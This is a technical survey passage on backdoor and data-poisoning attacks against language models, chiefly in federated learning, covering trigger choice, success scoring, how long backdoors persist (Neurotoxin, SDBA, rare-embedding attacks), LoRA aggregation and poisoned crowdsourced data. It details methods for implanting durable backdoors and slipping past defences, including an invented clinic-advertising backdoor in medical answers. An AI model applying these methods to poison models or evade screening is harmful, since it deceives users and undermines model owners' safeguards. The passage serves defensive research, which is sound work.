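$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\ln p(\tau \mid \text{earlier words, trigger})$$

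Because the earlier words varied, the model learned to respond to the trigger in any context. The loss excluded all other words, so training changed little else, which helped preserve ordinary accuracy.

One scaled-up submission brought the attack's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then gradually declined. The attacker could also insert ten different sentences at once, with at least 90% accuracy on each, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point.

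A vocabulary of 50,000 words was therefore no obstacle. The backdoor task was much easier than ordinary word prediction because the trigger sentence had only one correct ending, while ordinary sentences have many plausible ones.

The choice of word did matter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed either the target or the last word of the trigger and measured the norm of the update needed for high backdoor accuracy:

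| End of the trigger | Target | Times the target occurs in the data | Update norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "amazing" | 1,100,000 | 37.3 |
| "is" | "delicious" | 11,000 | 53.3 |
| "is" | "palatable" | 1,000 | 89.5 |
| "looks" | "delicious" | 11,000 | 45.7 |
| "tastes" | "delicious" | 11,000 | 26.7 |

Rarer targets needed larger updates, which are more likely to exceed a limit on update length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the last two rows to the rarity of the trigger words, since "is" occurs 8.6 million times and "tastes" only about 11,000. But "delicious" is also a more natural word after "tastes" than after "is", and counts of single words can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the attack is easier when the model already gives the target a relatively high probability.

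### Three ways to score a reply

A backdoor attack on a classifier succeeds if the output is the target label. For generated text, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) counts a success when the output matches the preset answer or contains it. These two rules can give very different success rates. A third option is to have another model judge the reply.

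Suppose an attacker wants a model to reply "Northgate Clinic can help." whenever a user asks where to have an injury treated. Here are five invented replies to a question about a swollen ankle. The exact-match rule requires that sentence and nothing else, the keyword rule requires only the words "Northgate Clinic", and the judge decides whether the reply recommends the clinic in a way that makes sense.

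| Reply | Exact match | Keyword | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Clinic can help. | yes | yes | yes |
| Rest the ankle and book a visit to Northgate Clinic. | no | yes | yes |
| Avoid Northgate Clinic and see your own doctor. | no | yes | no |
| The clinic in Northgate is very good with sprains. | no | no | yes |
| Northgate Clinic ankle Northgate Clinic ankle. | no | yes | no |
| **Attack success rate** | **20%** | **80%** | **60%** |

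Exact match works for a fixed phrase but misses almost every success when the reply is supposed to vary. A keyword rule counts warnings and gibberish as successes. For harmful requests, Iwahana and colleagues instead counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so the gibberish in the last row would pass that test too.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows how to make keyword scoring more informative. It uses 50 differently worded questions about a model's favourite thing of some kind. For an attack that promotes Catholicism, the strict score counts only "Catholicism", while the broader score also counts "Christianity" and "Eastern Orthodoxy". Another test uses questions about the model's least favourite thing, to check that the attack hasn't merely made the model say the word more often.

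A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but its result depends on what it is told to check. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies poisoned text summarisers, uses a different model for each aim: one for sentiment, one for toxic language and one for factual consistency. A summary can pass the first two checks and still contain a false number. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for instruction-tuned models, assesses success and quality separately. It uses matching rules to determine whether the attack worked. While preparing the poisoned examples, the researchers use a scoring model to rate how naturally each reply mentions the target.

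Clean accuracy also needs a substitute. The 2023 survey lists exact match and word overlap for question answering, overlap with reference texts for translation and summarisation, and perplexity for free text. An unchanged score on one of these measures doesn't rule out damage that another would detect.

### What an unattacked model would score

A classifier's ordinary mistakes can look like successful attacks, and how often they do depends on the number of classes. If an unattacked model with $K$ classes has accuracy $a$ and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong labels, its apparent attack success rate on inputs from outside the target class is

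$$\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

With 90% accuracy, this rate is 10% for two classes and about 1% for ten. With two classes, every mistake on these inputs counts as a "success" because there is only one wrong label.

A random guess among 50,000 words would hit the target 0.002% of the time, and an unattacked model would almost never recommend a clinic the attacker made up. If the clinic's name appears in even 5% of replies, someone has probably tampered with the model, whereas a 5% success rate on a two-class task would not be evidence of a backdoor. A 60% success rate is therefore much stronger evidence of a backdoor when the target is specific generated text than when it is a sentiment label.

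This advantage disappears when the target is broad or plausible. "Delicious" is a reasonable word to follow "pasta from Astoria is", so an unattacked model would choose it far more often than one time in 50,000. Without the trigger, Iwahana and colleagues' Mistral models failed to refuse 3% to 8% of harmful requests. One Qwen2.5 model failed to refuse 23%, so the attack's 75% success rate on that model with the trigger overstates the trigger's effect.

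*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) reports an attack meant to make a language model write negatively about the iPhone. With 150 poisoned examples, none of which contained the trigger phrase, nearly 20% of the generated texts were negative. A model trained on online comments will write some complaints about a phone even without poisoning, so the attack probably accounts for only part of that figure.

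### Advertisements in medical answers

Zhu and colleagues tested an attack in which a malicious server reconstructs text from clients' updates and uses it to poison the finished model. The target output combines a fixed message with a free reply, so the model should recommend a particular clinic or other service and still answer the user's question properly.

The experiments cover three medical datasets, one of mental-health counselling and one of legal advice, each with 10,000 training examples and 100 test questions. In the main experiments, four clients fine-tuned either all the weights or LoRA adapters. The server used GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 to write the poisoned examples, and the ranges below cover both versions:

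| Subject | LLaMA-3.1-8B, all weights | LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | Qwen3-8B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first dataset | 95% | 93–95% | 100% | 100% |
| Medical, second dataset | 95–100% | 90–100% | 80–85% | 92–95% |
| Mental health | 100% | 93% | 75% | 92–100% |
| Legal | 100% | 88–92% | 75–78% | 76–82% |

The abstract's attack success rate of nearly 100% fits the LLaMA results better than the Qwen results. Poor reconstruction doesn't explain Qwen's lower rates, because when all the weights were trainable, poisoning with the clients' real data did no better than poisoning with reconstructed data. It succeeded 78% of the time on the second medical dataset, 72% on mental health and 70% on legal advice. With only 100 test questions, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. Zhu and colleagues define the success rate only as the share of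 responses "successfully injected with the backdoor", and don't say whether this was judged by keyword matching, a person or a model.

The target was probably easier to learn than an entirely free-form reply. In the poisoned medical examples, each answer opened with nearly the same recommendation and then continued with the ordinary medical answer, so the model had to learn a short opening and could rely on what it already knew for the rest. It still adapted the recommendation to the question, for example by presenting the clinic as a specialist in the user's condition.

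The trigger was a fixed request at the end of the question. When Zhu and colleagues reworded it, the attack's success rate on LLaMA with all weights trained fell from 95% to 92% on the first medical dataset and from 100% to 90% on the mental health dataset. The model had evidently learned to respond to the kind of request as well as its exact words. A real user might therefore trigger the backdoor by accident, which would be useful to an advertiser.

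To measure answer quality, Zhu and colleagues used two automatic scores and a judge. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order, and BERTScore compares the two texts' meanings through their embeddings. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, graded each answer out of ten on several criteria. These are the results for LLaMA on the first medical dataset, with all weights trained and poisoned examples written by GPT-4.1:

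| Model and question | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked, ordinary question | 0.19 | 0.74 | 7.69 |
| Backdoored, ordinary question | 0.17 | 0.74 | 7.41 |
| Backdoored, triggered question | 0.17 | 0.74 | 6.02 |

The automatic scores barely changed when the trigger appeared, while the judge's average dropped by well over a point. ROUGE-L could not fall much because it was already very low for the unattacked model, since a good medical answer can use quite different words from the reference.

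Zhu and colleagues say the drop is concentrated in criteria such as bias and incorrect content, where the judge penalises promotion by design. The bias score fell furthest, from 8.57 to 4.65. Without those two criteria, the average of the other five still falls from 7.50 to 6.32. The judge rated the triggered answers as less complete, less empathetic and potentially more harmful. On legal questions, where none of the criteria concerned advertising, the triggered answers scored 7.82, slightly above the unattacked model's 7.61. Whether the answers count as good therefore depends partly on the judge's criteria.

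The reported results don't include how often the advertisement appeared in answers to ordinary questions. The judge's bias scores are indirect evidence, since promotional content lowers them. On ordinary questions from the first medical dataset, the score was 8.57 without the attack and 8.50 with it. On the second medical dataset, with examples written by DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 8.32 to 6.75, so some advertisements may have appeared without the trigger.

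These results show that a large language model can learn to place an attacker's message in a relevant answer, but not that one malicious client could teach it to do so, because the server added the backdoor and no averaging diluted it. On the first medical dataset, the server's final training moved the layers that Zhu and colleagues measured by 0.419, compared with an average of 0.144 between ordinary rounds. One of four equally weighted clients would have to submit a change of about 1.68 to cause the same shift in one round, assuming the other three updates cancelled out.

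*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that untrusted data spread among honest clients may be a more practical backdoor threat than a few malicious clients.

A client's backdoor would also have to survive further honest training. Zhu and colleagues waited until the end of training to insert theirs because they expected honest updates to weaken an earlier one, and a test of local training supports this. When a client continued to train the finished model on its own clean data, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100. Each client took four steps per round in the main experiments, so 100 steps equal one client's training over 25 rounds.

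## How long does a text backdoor last after the attacker stops?

Clean training almost erased Zhu and colleagues' medical backdoor within 100 steps, but other text backdoors have lasted for hundreds of rounds. Much of the difference depends on whether honest clients update the parameters that the backdoor uses. When the trigger is a rare word, the backdoor can use parameters that honest clients hardly ever update. Image models have no parameters quite like these.

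The usual measure of persistence is lifespan, the number of rounds the attack success rate stays above some threshold (often 50%) after the last malicious update.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain the erosion with a single weight. Suppose that the backdoor needs this weight at 3.0, while the ordinary task works best with it at 2.0. Honest clients don't know about the backdoor, but their training keeps pulling the weight back towards 2.0. If each round closes a share $\lambda$ of the remaining gap, then after $t$ rounds the weight is

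$$2.0 + (1-\lambda)^t$$

Suppose also that the backdoor works as long as the weight stays above 2.5. If honest training closes 10% of the gap per round, the backdoor lasts six rounds. At 1% per round it lasts 68 rounds, and at 0%, honest training never removes it. A real backdoor uses many weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Honest training can be slow to erase a backdoor, both because it rarely changes the weights involved and because honest clients have no data that contradict the backdoor. An attacker who relabels ordinary pictures of dogs has to compete with every client that has correctly labelled dogs. A backdoor triggered by text about pasta from Astoria is less likely to be overwritten because few clients have such text.

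### The row of a rare word

Because clients mostly train the embedding rows of words in their own data, a rare word's row can go a long time without an honest update. Suppose that one client in 1,000 has a certain word and that ten clients take part in each round. The chance that at least one of them trains that word's row is

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%$$

so about 100 rounds pass between honest updates to it. For a word that half of all clients use, the chance is 99.9% in every round.

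In the attack from *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022), the malicious client first trains normally, then trains the backdoor by changing only the embedding rows of rare trigger words such as "cf". Other clients barely change these rows, so the server's averaging shrinks the malicious change but doesn't reverse it. With ten equally weighted clients, one submission moves a row a tenth of the way to the attacker's value. Ten submissions move it 65% of the way, even if many honest rounds pass between them.

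The rest of the network keeps changing, however, so a row that worked with the model from an earlier round may not work with the current one. Yoo and Kwak address this with gradient ensembling, which trains the row against several versions of the shared model that the attacker received in earlier rounds. A row that works with all of them is more likely to work with the next one.

They tested both versions on DistilBERT in a federation of 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The datasets were SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, whose texts fall into twenty topics. These are the attack success rates in the final round:

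| Dataset | Differences between clients' data | Rare rows only | With gradient ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | large | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | medium | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | small | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| SST-2 | medium | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | small | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Clean accuracy was about the same as without an attack. When the attacker changed the whole embedding table instead, clean accuracy dropped and the backdoor worked less well. That fits the explanation, since honest clients were also training most of the other rows.

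These figures don't measure persistence after the attacker stops, because the attacker kept returning, on average every ten rounds for 20 Newsgroups and every twenty for SST-2. Yoo and Kwak come closest to measuring it in a longer run on SST-2, in which the attacker took part about once in 100 rounds. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after 200 rounds. They don't say whether the backdoor survived dozens of honest rounds or the attacker's last update came near the end.

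The same isolation makes the attack easy to stop with the right aggregation rule. If nine clients leave a row unchanged and one changes it a lot, the coordinate-wise median of the ten changes is zero. Yoo and Kwak found that the median countered the attack unless the share of malicious clients was unrealistically high, although it made aggregation four to five times slower. In the Dim-Krum experiments, however, an embedding-only attack succeeded 80.73% of the time under the median. This is hard to explain if honest clients left the trigger's row unchanged, so the rows in that experiment may have been less isolated than the theory assumes.

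A backdoor stored in the embedding rows of rare words is also less protected in models such as GPT-2. These models use the same embedding table to score possible next words, so honest training changes even the rows for words that appear in no client's data. Clients that train only LoRA adapters usually leave the table frozen, which would prevent the attacker from storing a backdoor there.

### Common words, syntax and style

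The argument for rare words suggests that other triggers should fade faster. Nearly every client trains the embedding row of a common word. Syntax triggers and most style triggers have no row of their own, so the model has to recognise them in layers that all honest text passes through. Biblical English might get some protection from words like "unto". None of the persistence experiments described here tests this inference for syntax or style.

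Qi and colleagues chose a sentence template as their trigger because it was rare in their data. Such a backdoor might fade quickly because honest clients would constantly train the layers that recognise the template, but it might also last because those clients would have few examples that contradict the link between the template and the target label.

For common words there is a partial test. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next word in Reddit comments. Ten of 8,000 clients took part in each round, and during the attack one of the ten was malicious. The backdoor completed a phrase with an insult. Two of the phrases consisted of words that are very common on Reddit, while "Roads in Athens are" and similar phrases were more unusual. These are the lifespans, in rounds, after ordinary attacks of different lengths:

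| Trigger | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People in [place] are" | 11 | 18 | 44 | 55 |
| "[Skin colour] people are" | 17 | 25 | 78 | 108 |
| "Roads in [place] are" | 18 | 63 | 124 | 159 |

The unusual phrase lasted longest in every column, though only by one round after the shortest attack. The phrases also had different target words, so the trigger's rarity may not be the only reason. The length of the attack mattered at least as much as the phrase, which makes lifespans from different papers hard to compare. *BackFed* also criticizes persistence experiments.

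Zhang and colleagues then shortened the second trigger. After 80 rounds of attack, the backdoor lasted 78 rounds with all three words, 54 with two, and 32 with only the word for a skin colour. They attribute the decline to honest clients overwriting the embedding of a single common word. But shortening the trigger also lengthened the target, because the model had to produce the missing words before the insult, and either change could have weakened the backdoor.

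### Avoiding the parameters that honest clients change

An attacker who wants a common trigger can look elsewhere in the model for parameters that honest updates barely change. Neurotoxin, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this. A small share of the parameters accounts for most of the change in an honest update, so the attacker estimates from the previous round which ones these are and trains the backdoor using only the others.

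After 40 rounds of attack, avoiding these parameters extended the lifespans of the three Reddit backdoors from 11, 17 and 18 rounds to 67, 70 and 54. The second trigger was tested at three lengths, and the single-word version gained most: its lifespan after 80 rounds of attack rose from 32 to 122 rounds. All these experiments capped the norm of updates. When the attacker avoided too many parameters, the backdoor faded sooner than one from an ordinary attack, presumably because the network could not learn it well with the parameters that remained.

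The server can still change parameters that honest clients leave alone. When the server added a little random noise in every round, the lifespan of the second Reddit backdoor fell from 70 to 41 rounds with Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 with the ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise affected the ordinary backdoor less because honest updates were already disturbing it constantly.

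They also measured how sensitive a backdoor is to small changes in the weights. If a random disturbance with variance $s^2$ hits every weight near a minimum of the backdoor's loss, the loss rises on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves around that point, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. On CIFAR-10 images, the trace was 2,331 for the ordinary backdoor and 668 for Neurotoxin's. The same disturbance would therefore raise the ordinary backdoor's loss about three and a half times as much. Honest updates aren't random, so this supports the explanation without proving it.

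Neurotoxin made little difference on GPT-2, because the ordinary backdoor already lasted much longer there than in the LSTM. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models. However, they attacked GPT-2 from the first round of federated training and the LSTM from round 2,000, so the attacks began at quite different stages of that training.

### Which layers keep the backdoor

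Neurotoxin chooses which parameters to attack, and *SDBA*, by Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), also chooses which layers. They trained the backdoor in one type of layer at a time and measured how quickly it faded.

In the LSTM, the most important weights were those that bring each new word into the network's memory. A backdoor in these weights alone took hold but soon faded. The weights that carry the memory from one word to the next could not hold a backdoor by themselves, but adding them to the first group made it last somewhat longer. Avoiding frequently changed parameters helped in the first group and did harm in the second. (The paper's discussion section claims that less avoidance was better in the first group too, which contradicts its own results.)

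In GPT-2, the best place for the backdoor was the first half of each feed-forward block. These blocks follow the attention layers and process each token's vector separately, expanding it and then compressing it. Choe and colleagues cite research that interprets the first half as a detector of patterns in the text, which would make it a natural place to recognise a trigger. Within this layer, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker didn't avoid any parameters, so Neurotoxin's principle didn't help.

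The best settings for both the LSTM and GPT-2 left out the embedding table. The triggers were phrases of mostly common words, such as "People in [country] are", so this is consistent with the idea that only rare words benefit from having their own row in the table. Choe and colleagues didn't test a rare-word trigger.

They designed the attack to escape screening as well as erosion, and report that it got past all six defences they tried on the LSTM. These are the lifespans for next-word prediction on Reddit, with a threshold of 50%:

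| Model and defence | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, norm clipping | 61 | 107 |
| LSTM, weak noise | 25 | 25 |
| LSTM, Multi-Krum | 49 | 61 |
| LSTM, FLAME | 55 | 62 |
| LSTM, norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 | 13 |
| LSTM, weak noise and Multi-Krum | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-2, no defence | 391 | 565 |
| GPT-2, norm clipping | 423 | 561 |
| GPT-2, weak noise | 188 | 380 |

Without a defence, an ordinary backdoor in GPT-2 lasted 355 rounds, so Neurotoxin added only about 10%. For the undefended LSTM, Choe and colleagues give lifespans only for a threshold of 3%, at which the backdoor has practically disappeared. The ordinary attack lasted 36 rounds, Neurotoxin 118 and SDBA 166. With norm clipping, SDBA lasted 218 rounds at the same threshold. This increase is more likely due to large variation between runs than to the defence, so small differences in the table may mean nothing.

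The paper is also inconsistent about when the count starts. Its formula counts rounds from the beginning of the attack, but its text counts them from the end. The LSTM figures almost certainly count from the end, because that attack lasted 100 rounds and an ordinary backdoor would hardly have disappeared after 36 rounds while the attacker was still inserting it. For GPT-2, which was attacked for 30 rounds, both starting points are possible, but the ranking is the same either way.

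This comparison of LSTM and GPT-2 is better than the earlier one because both models had trained on honest data before the attack, but other differences still confound it. GPT-2 had been pretrained and had a different trigger. It was also still learning during the attack rounds, since its accuracy rose by about three points even in a run with no attacker.

Persistence also varied between tasks. In LSTM sentiment classifiers, the SDBA backdoor lasted well on IMDb film reviews, but on Sentiment140 tweets it was hard to implant a backdoor with any of the attacks. On a question-answering task with T5, another transformer, SDBA lasted longer than Neurotoxin after only five rounds of attack.

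Choe and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum or FLAME on GPT-2 because they thought it would take too much computation. Kim and colleagues ran both defenses on a version of GPT-2 nearly three times as large, so other researchers could fill this gap in the evidence.

### Erosion as a defence

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's owner can simply wait for honest training to gradually remove a backdoor. An owner without enough computing power hands out training one step at a time, giving each step to a single outside trainer. Nobody averages the steps, so each one acts on the model at full strength, whether the trainer is honest or malicious.

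In their model, a backdoor disappears after enough honest steps in a row, and any malicious step in between restores it completely. If it can survive $\pi$ honest steps, and each step goes to an honest trainer with probability $q$ and to a malicious one with probability $p = 1-q$, the expected time until it disappears is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

In their experiments, $\pi$ was about 27. The formula then gives about 32 steps if 1% of trainers are malicious and about 180 steps if 10% are. If half are malicious, it gives more than 500 million steps, because a run of 28 honest steps almost never happens.

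The experiments used the last of these cases. A hundred trainers, half of them malicious, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger. Honest training alone left the attack success rate at 99.52%, close to the 99.80% for a single trainer without honest competition. Seddik and colleagues then had the owner check a random 10% of the steps and give less work to trainers it caught. This cut the rate to 7.20%, left clean accuracy unchanged at 80%, and added about 3% to computing time. The checks were simulated and assumed to catch 90% of malicious steps.

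Despite the paper's title, absorption did very little until auditing had removed the malicious trainers. It might work better with fewer attackers, as the attack's success rate in the same study fell steeply when the share of honest trainers rose.

None of this has been shown for language models, which the paper mentions only in its discussion. The auditing would also be hard to transfer to federated learning, because the owner has to check a step against the data behind it, and federated clients keep their data private. For a text backdoor, $\pi$ would probably also depend on the trigger. If the backdoor is in the row of a rare word, most honest steps don't change that row, so the backdoor might last for far more than 27 honest steps.

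### Do image backdoors last longer?

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, ran the same attack on images and text. The attacker simulates the next few rounds, using its own data to stand in for the other clients', and picks the update that leaves the backdoor working at the end of them. The malicious client took part in 50 to 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. These are the average success rates after the last malicious update:

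| Task and trigger | Ordinary attack | Anticipating other clients |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, pixel pattern | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID, pixel pattern | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, "pasta from Astoria is" | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140, tweets naming the director Yorgos Lanthimos | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The image backdoors did much better, but not necessarily because they faded more slowly. The Reddit attack had half as many malicious updates as the others. Its ordinary version averaged only 14.0% even counting from the first update, so it was weak from the start. The anticipating attack on Sentiment140 did fade, averaging 50.5% from the first malicious update onward but 29.9% after the last. An unattacked classifier also mislabels some positive tweets, so the backdoor may account for little of even the 29.9%.

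The backdoor triggered by the director's name did not last, even though the name is rare. The attacker could change any weight in the model, so nothing confined the backdoor to the embedding rows for the name. A rare trigger may get the full benefit of its rarity only with an attack like Yoo and Kwak's, which leaves the shared layers unchanged.

Backdoors also lasted a long time in the image models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Their attacker relabelled pictures of one class as another, without adding a pattern. The ordinary backdoor lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100, and Neurotoxin extended these lifespans to 279 and 1,723. They attribute the longer lifespans on CIFAR-100 to honest clients holding fewer relevant pictures. When the attacker instead relabelled unusual pictures, of Southwest Airlines planes, the backdoor on CIFAR-100 faded too slowly for them to measure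 its lifespan. The image attacks ran for 200 or 250 rounds, though, compared with 40 to 100 for the Reddit triggers, and longer attacks leave more durable backdoors.

Most of the ways to prolong a text backdoor also exist for images. An attacker can avoid the parameters that honest clients change most, anticipate other clients' updates, or choose inputs that honest clients rarely have. Choosing the right layer could also work in a ViT, which has the same feed-forward blocks as GPT-2, although Choe and colleagues tested only language models. Putting the backdoor in a rare word's embedding row does not carry over, because a ViT has no vocabulary table. It has only the shared matrix $E$, which honest clients train with every image.

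That should make patch triggers in ViTs less durable than rare words in language models, but nobody seems to have compared them. The image models in all these experiments were convolutional networks. The only test on a federated ViT is in the brain-scan preprint by Sudheer and colleagues, who followed the backdoor for fifteen honest rounds, too few to show when it would have stopped working.

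## What changes when clients train small adapters of a large language model?

The parameters that clients can change partly determine how a client can attack and how long the backdoor lasts. A client that fine-tunes a large language model with LoRA can change only the small matrices $A$ and $B$. The rest of the model stays frozen, as it does in federated prompt tuning of CLIP.

### What the attacker can still change

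In federated instruction tuning, the clients are usually organisations that train a shared adapter on their own instructions and answers. A typical attention matrix in LLaMA-2-7B is 4,096 by 4,096 and has about 16.8 million weights, while the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ for it have 262,144 in total at rank 32. In the *FedGraph* experiments, clients train a quarter of one per cent of the model's 6.7 billion parameters.

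The embedding table is normally frozen too, so Yoo and Kwak's attack can't alter the rows of rare words. A rare word can still be the trigger, because the adapter can learn to respond to the word's existing embedding. But the backdoor is then stored in matrices that every honest client trains on every example, so it should lose the protection that made some rare-word backdoors last. The adapter experiments described here keep the poisoned data in place throughout training, so they don't test this.

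A frozen embedding table could also make triggers less exact. Suppose an adapter of rank 1 receives the trigger's embedding, (1, 0, 0). If $A$ is the row (1, 0, 0), the adapter's response is 1. A token with the similar embedding (0.8, 0.4, 0) gets a response of 0.8, and an unrelated token at (0, 0, 1) gets 0. The adapter could separate the trigger from the similar token by learning $A$ = (1, −2, 0), which gives responses of 1 and 0. But training does little to favour that solution unless some examples pair the similar token with an ordinary answer. Honest clients might supply such examples if the similar token is common in their data. Real adapters have higher ranks, and beyond the first layer they receive vectors that already mix in the surrounding words, so this example only shows why a backdoor might spread to tokens with similar embeddings.

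### Averaging two matrices that belong together

Servers often average the clients' $A$ matrices and $B$ matrices separately, but the model uses the product $BA$. Take two clients whose matrices are single numbers:

| | $A$ | $B$ | $BA$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First client | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second client | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The clients' corrections average 5, but the server ends up with $A = 2$ and $B = 2$, so the model applies a correction of 4. For $n$ clients with equal weight, the server's product is

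$$\bar B\bar A = \left(\frac1n\sum_i B_i\right)\left(\frac1n\sum_j A_j\right) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i B_iA_i + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j} B_iA_j$$

The product of each client's own $B$ and $A$ has a weight of $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. The other terms multiply one client's $B$ by another client's $A$, a pair that nobody trained to work together. In the example, the clients' own products contribute 2.5 and the cross terms contribute 1.5.

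The difference between the two ways of averaging is

$$\frac1n\sum_i B_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \frac1n\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)$$

which comes to 1 in the example. It disappears if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and it can grow when they disagree about both, as they may with non-IID data.

With ten clients, the attacker's own product has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10. This does not make the backdoor ten times weaker, because the attacker's matrices also appear in the cross terms, and all clients start the round from the same $A$ and $B$. Suppose the honest clients leave these unchanged and the attacker changes them by $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$. The server's product is then

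$$\left(B+\frac{\Delta B}{n}\right)\left(A+\frac{\Delta A}{n}\right) = BA + \frac{\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A}{n} + \frac{\Delta B\,\Delta A}{n^2}$$

Only the last term, the product of the two changes, shrinks by $n^2$, and it is small when both changes are small. For example, if both shared values are 2, an attacker who submits 3 for each is trying to raise their product from 4 to 9. With nine other clients who leave the values at 2, averaging the products would raise it to 4.5. Averaging the matrices separately raises it to 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41, so the attacker loses less than a fifth of the effect.

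Model replacement still works in principle. If the attacker multiplies both $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ by ten, averaging produces exactly the matrices it wants. In practice, scaling up an adapter may do too much damage. *FedGraph* reports that when malicious clients doubled their updates, the model's output degenerated into strings such as "2024 2024", though the experiment doesn't show whether multiplying $A$ by $B$ caused this.

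Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, also point out that different pairs of matrices can have the same product. If one client holds 1 and 4 and another holds 4 and 1, both apply a correction of 4, but averaging their matrices separately gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Some servers therefore average the products and then look for a new pair of small matrices whose product is close to that average. They have to compress the average because ten rank-4 corrections can produce one with a rank of up to 40. Compression might discard a weak backdoor and keep a strong one, but none of the experiments described here compares attack success under the two averaging methods.

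### Poison in honest clients' data

An attacker may not need to submit an adapter. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu assume every client is honest. The attacker publishes poisoned examples or contributes them to a crowdsourced dataset, and clients unknowingly collect them. In one example, a question that begins with "Firstly" gets a normal answer followed by a link to a malicious website.

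One study tested the ordinary word "Firstly" and rare tokens such as "cf" as triggers, using Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on two sets of factual questions. Ten clients trained LoRA adapters for 100 rounds. The attack succeeded between 93% and 99.5% of the time when 10% of the training examples were poisoned and spread over all the clients, and "Firstly" worked about as well as the rare tokens. The success rate exceeded 70% with 2% of the examples poisoned and levelled off near 95% once 6% were poisoned. The study's summary figure is a success rate above 85% with less than 10% of the examples poisoned.

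Averaging doesn't dilute this attack because all the clients contribute to it. Suppose each client's update contains the same backdoor component $b$ and its own random variation $\varepsilon_i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average is

$$b + \frac1n\sum_i \varepsilon_i$$

and the random part has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With ten clients, the backdoor keeps its full size while the variation around it shrinks by about two thirds. If only one client had the poisoned data, the average would contain $b/10$.

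Zhao, Hu and Liu measure this effect with a "backdoor signal-to-noise ratio". They estimate the direction of the backdoor by subtracting the mean update of clean clients from the mean update of affected clients. If $p$ is the part of the global update $\Delta$ that lies along this direction, then

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert p\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - p\rVert^2}$$

For example, if the global update is (3, 4) and the backdoor lies along the first axis, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. During training, the ratio rose quickly and then slowly declined. They attribute the decline to the model having learned the backdoor, after which the poisoned examples cause little loss and affected clients send much the same updates as clean ones. A server that starts screening late may therefore find little to detect.

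A server could not calculate the ratio, because it would need to know which clients have poisoned data. The ratio peaked when half the clients were affected and fell beyond that point, which Zhao, Hu and Liu attribute to having too few clean clients for comparison. In their main results, every client is affected, so there is no clean group and the ratio is undefined. The ratio can therefore explain only the experiments in which some clients were clean.

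In the paper's tests, Krum and FreqFed, a defence that groups updates by their frequency components, both kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, so the paper's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" is too broad. Both defences failed once most clients had poisoned data. They look for a minority of clients that differs from the rest, and no such minority exists when every client has the same proportion of poisoned examples. Removing clients then leaves that proportion unchanged.

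### The number or the share of poisoned examples

In these experiments, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together, so the results don't show which matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two outside federated learning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor either one. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

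If this holds in a federation, adding honest clients with clean data would protect the model less than the falling share of poisoned examples suggests. But with averaging, the attack's success also depends on how the poisoned examples are spread across clients. When four of Zhao, Hu and Liu's ten clients had 10% poisoned data, 4% of all the examples were poisoned and the attack succeeded just over 60% of the time. With half as many poisoned examples spread over all ten clients, it succeeded more than 70% of the time.

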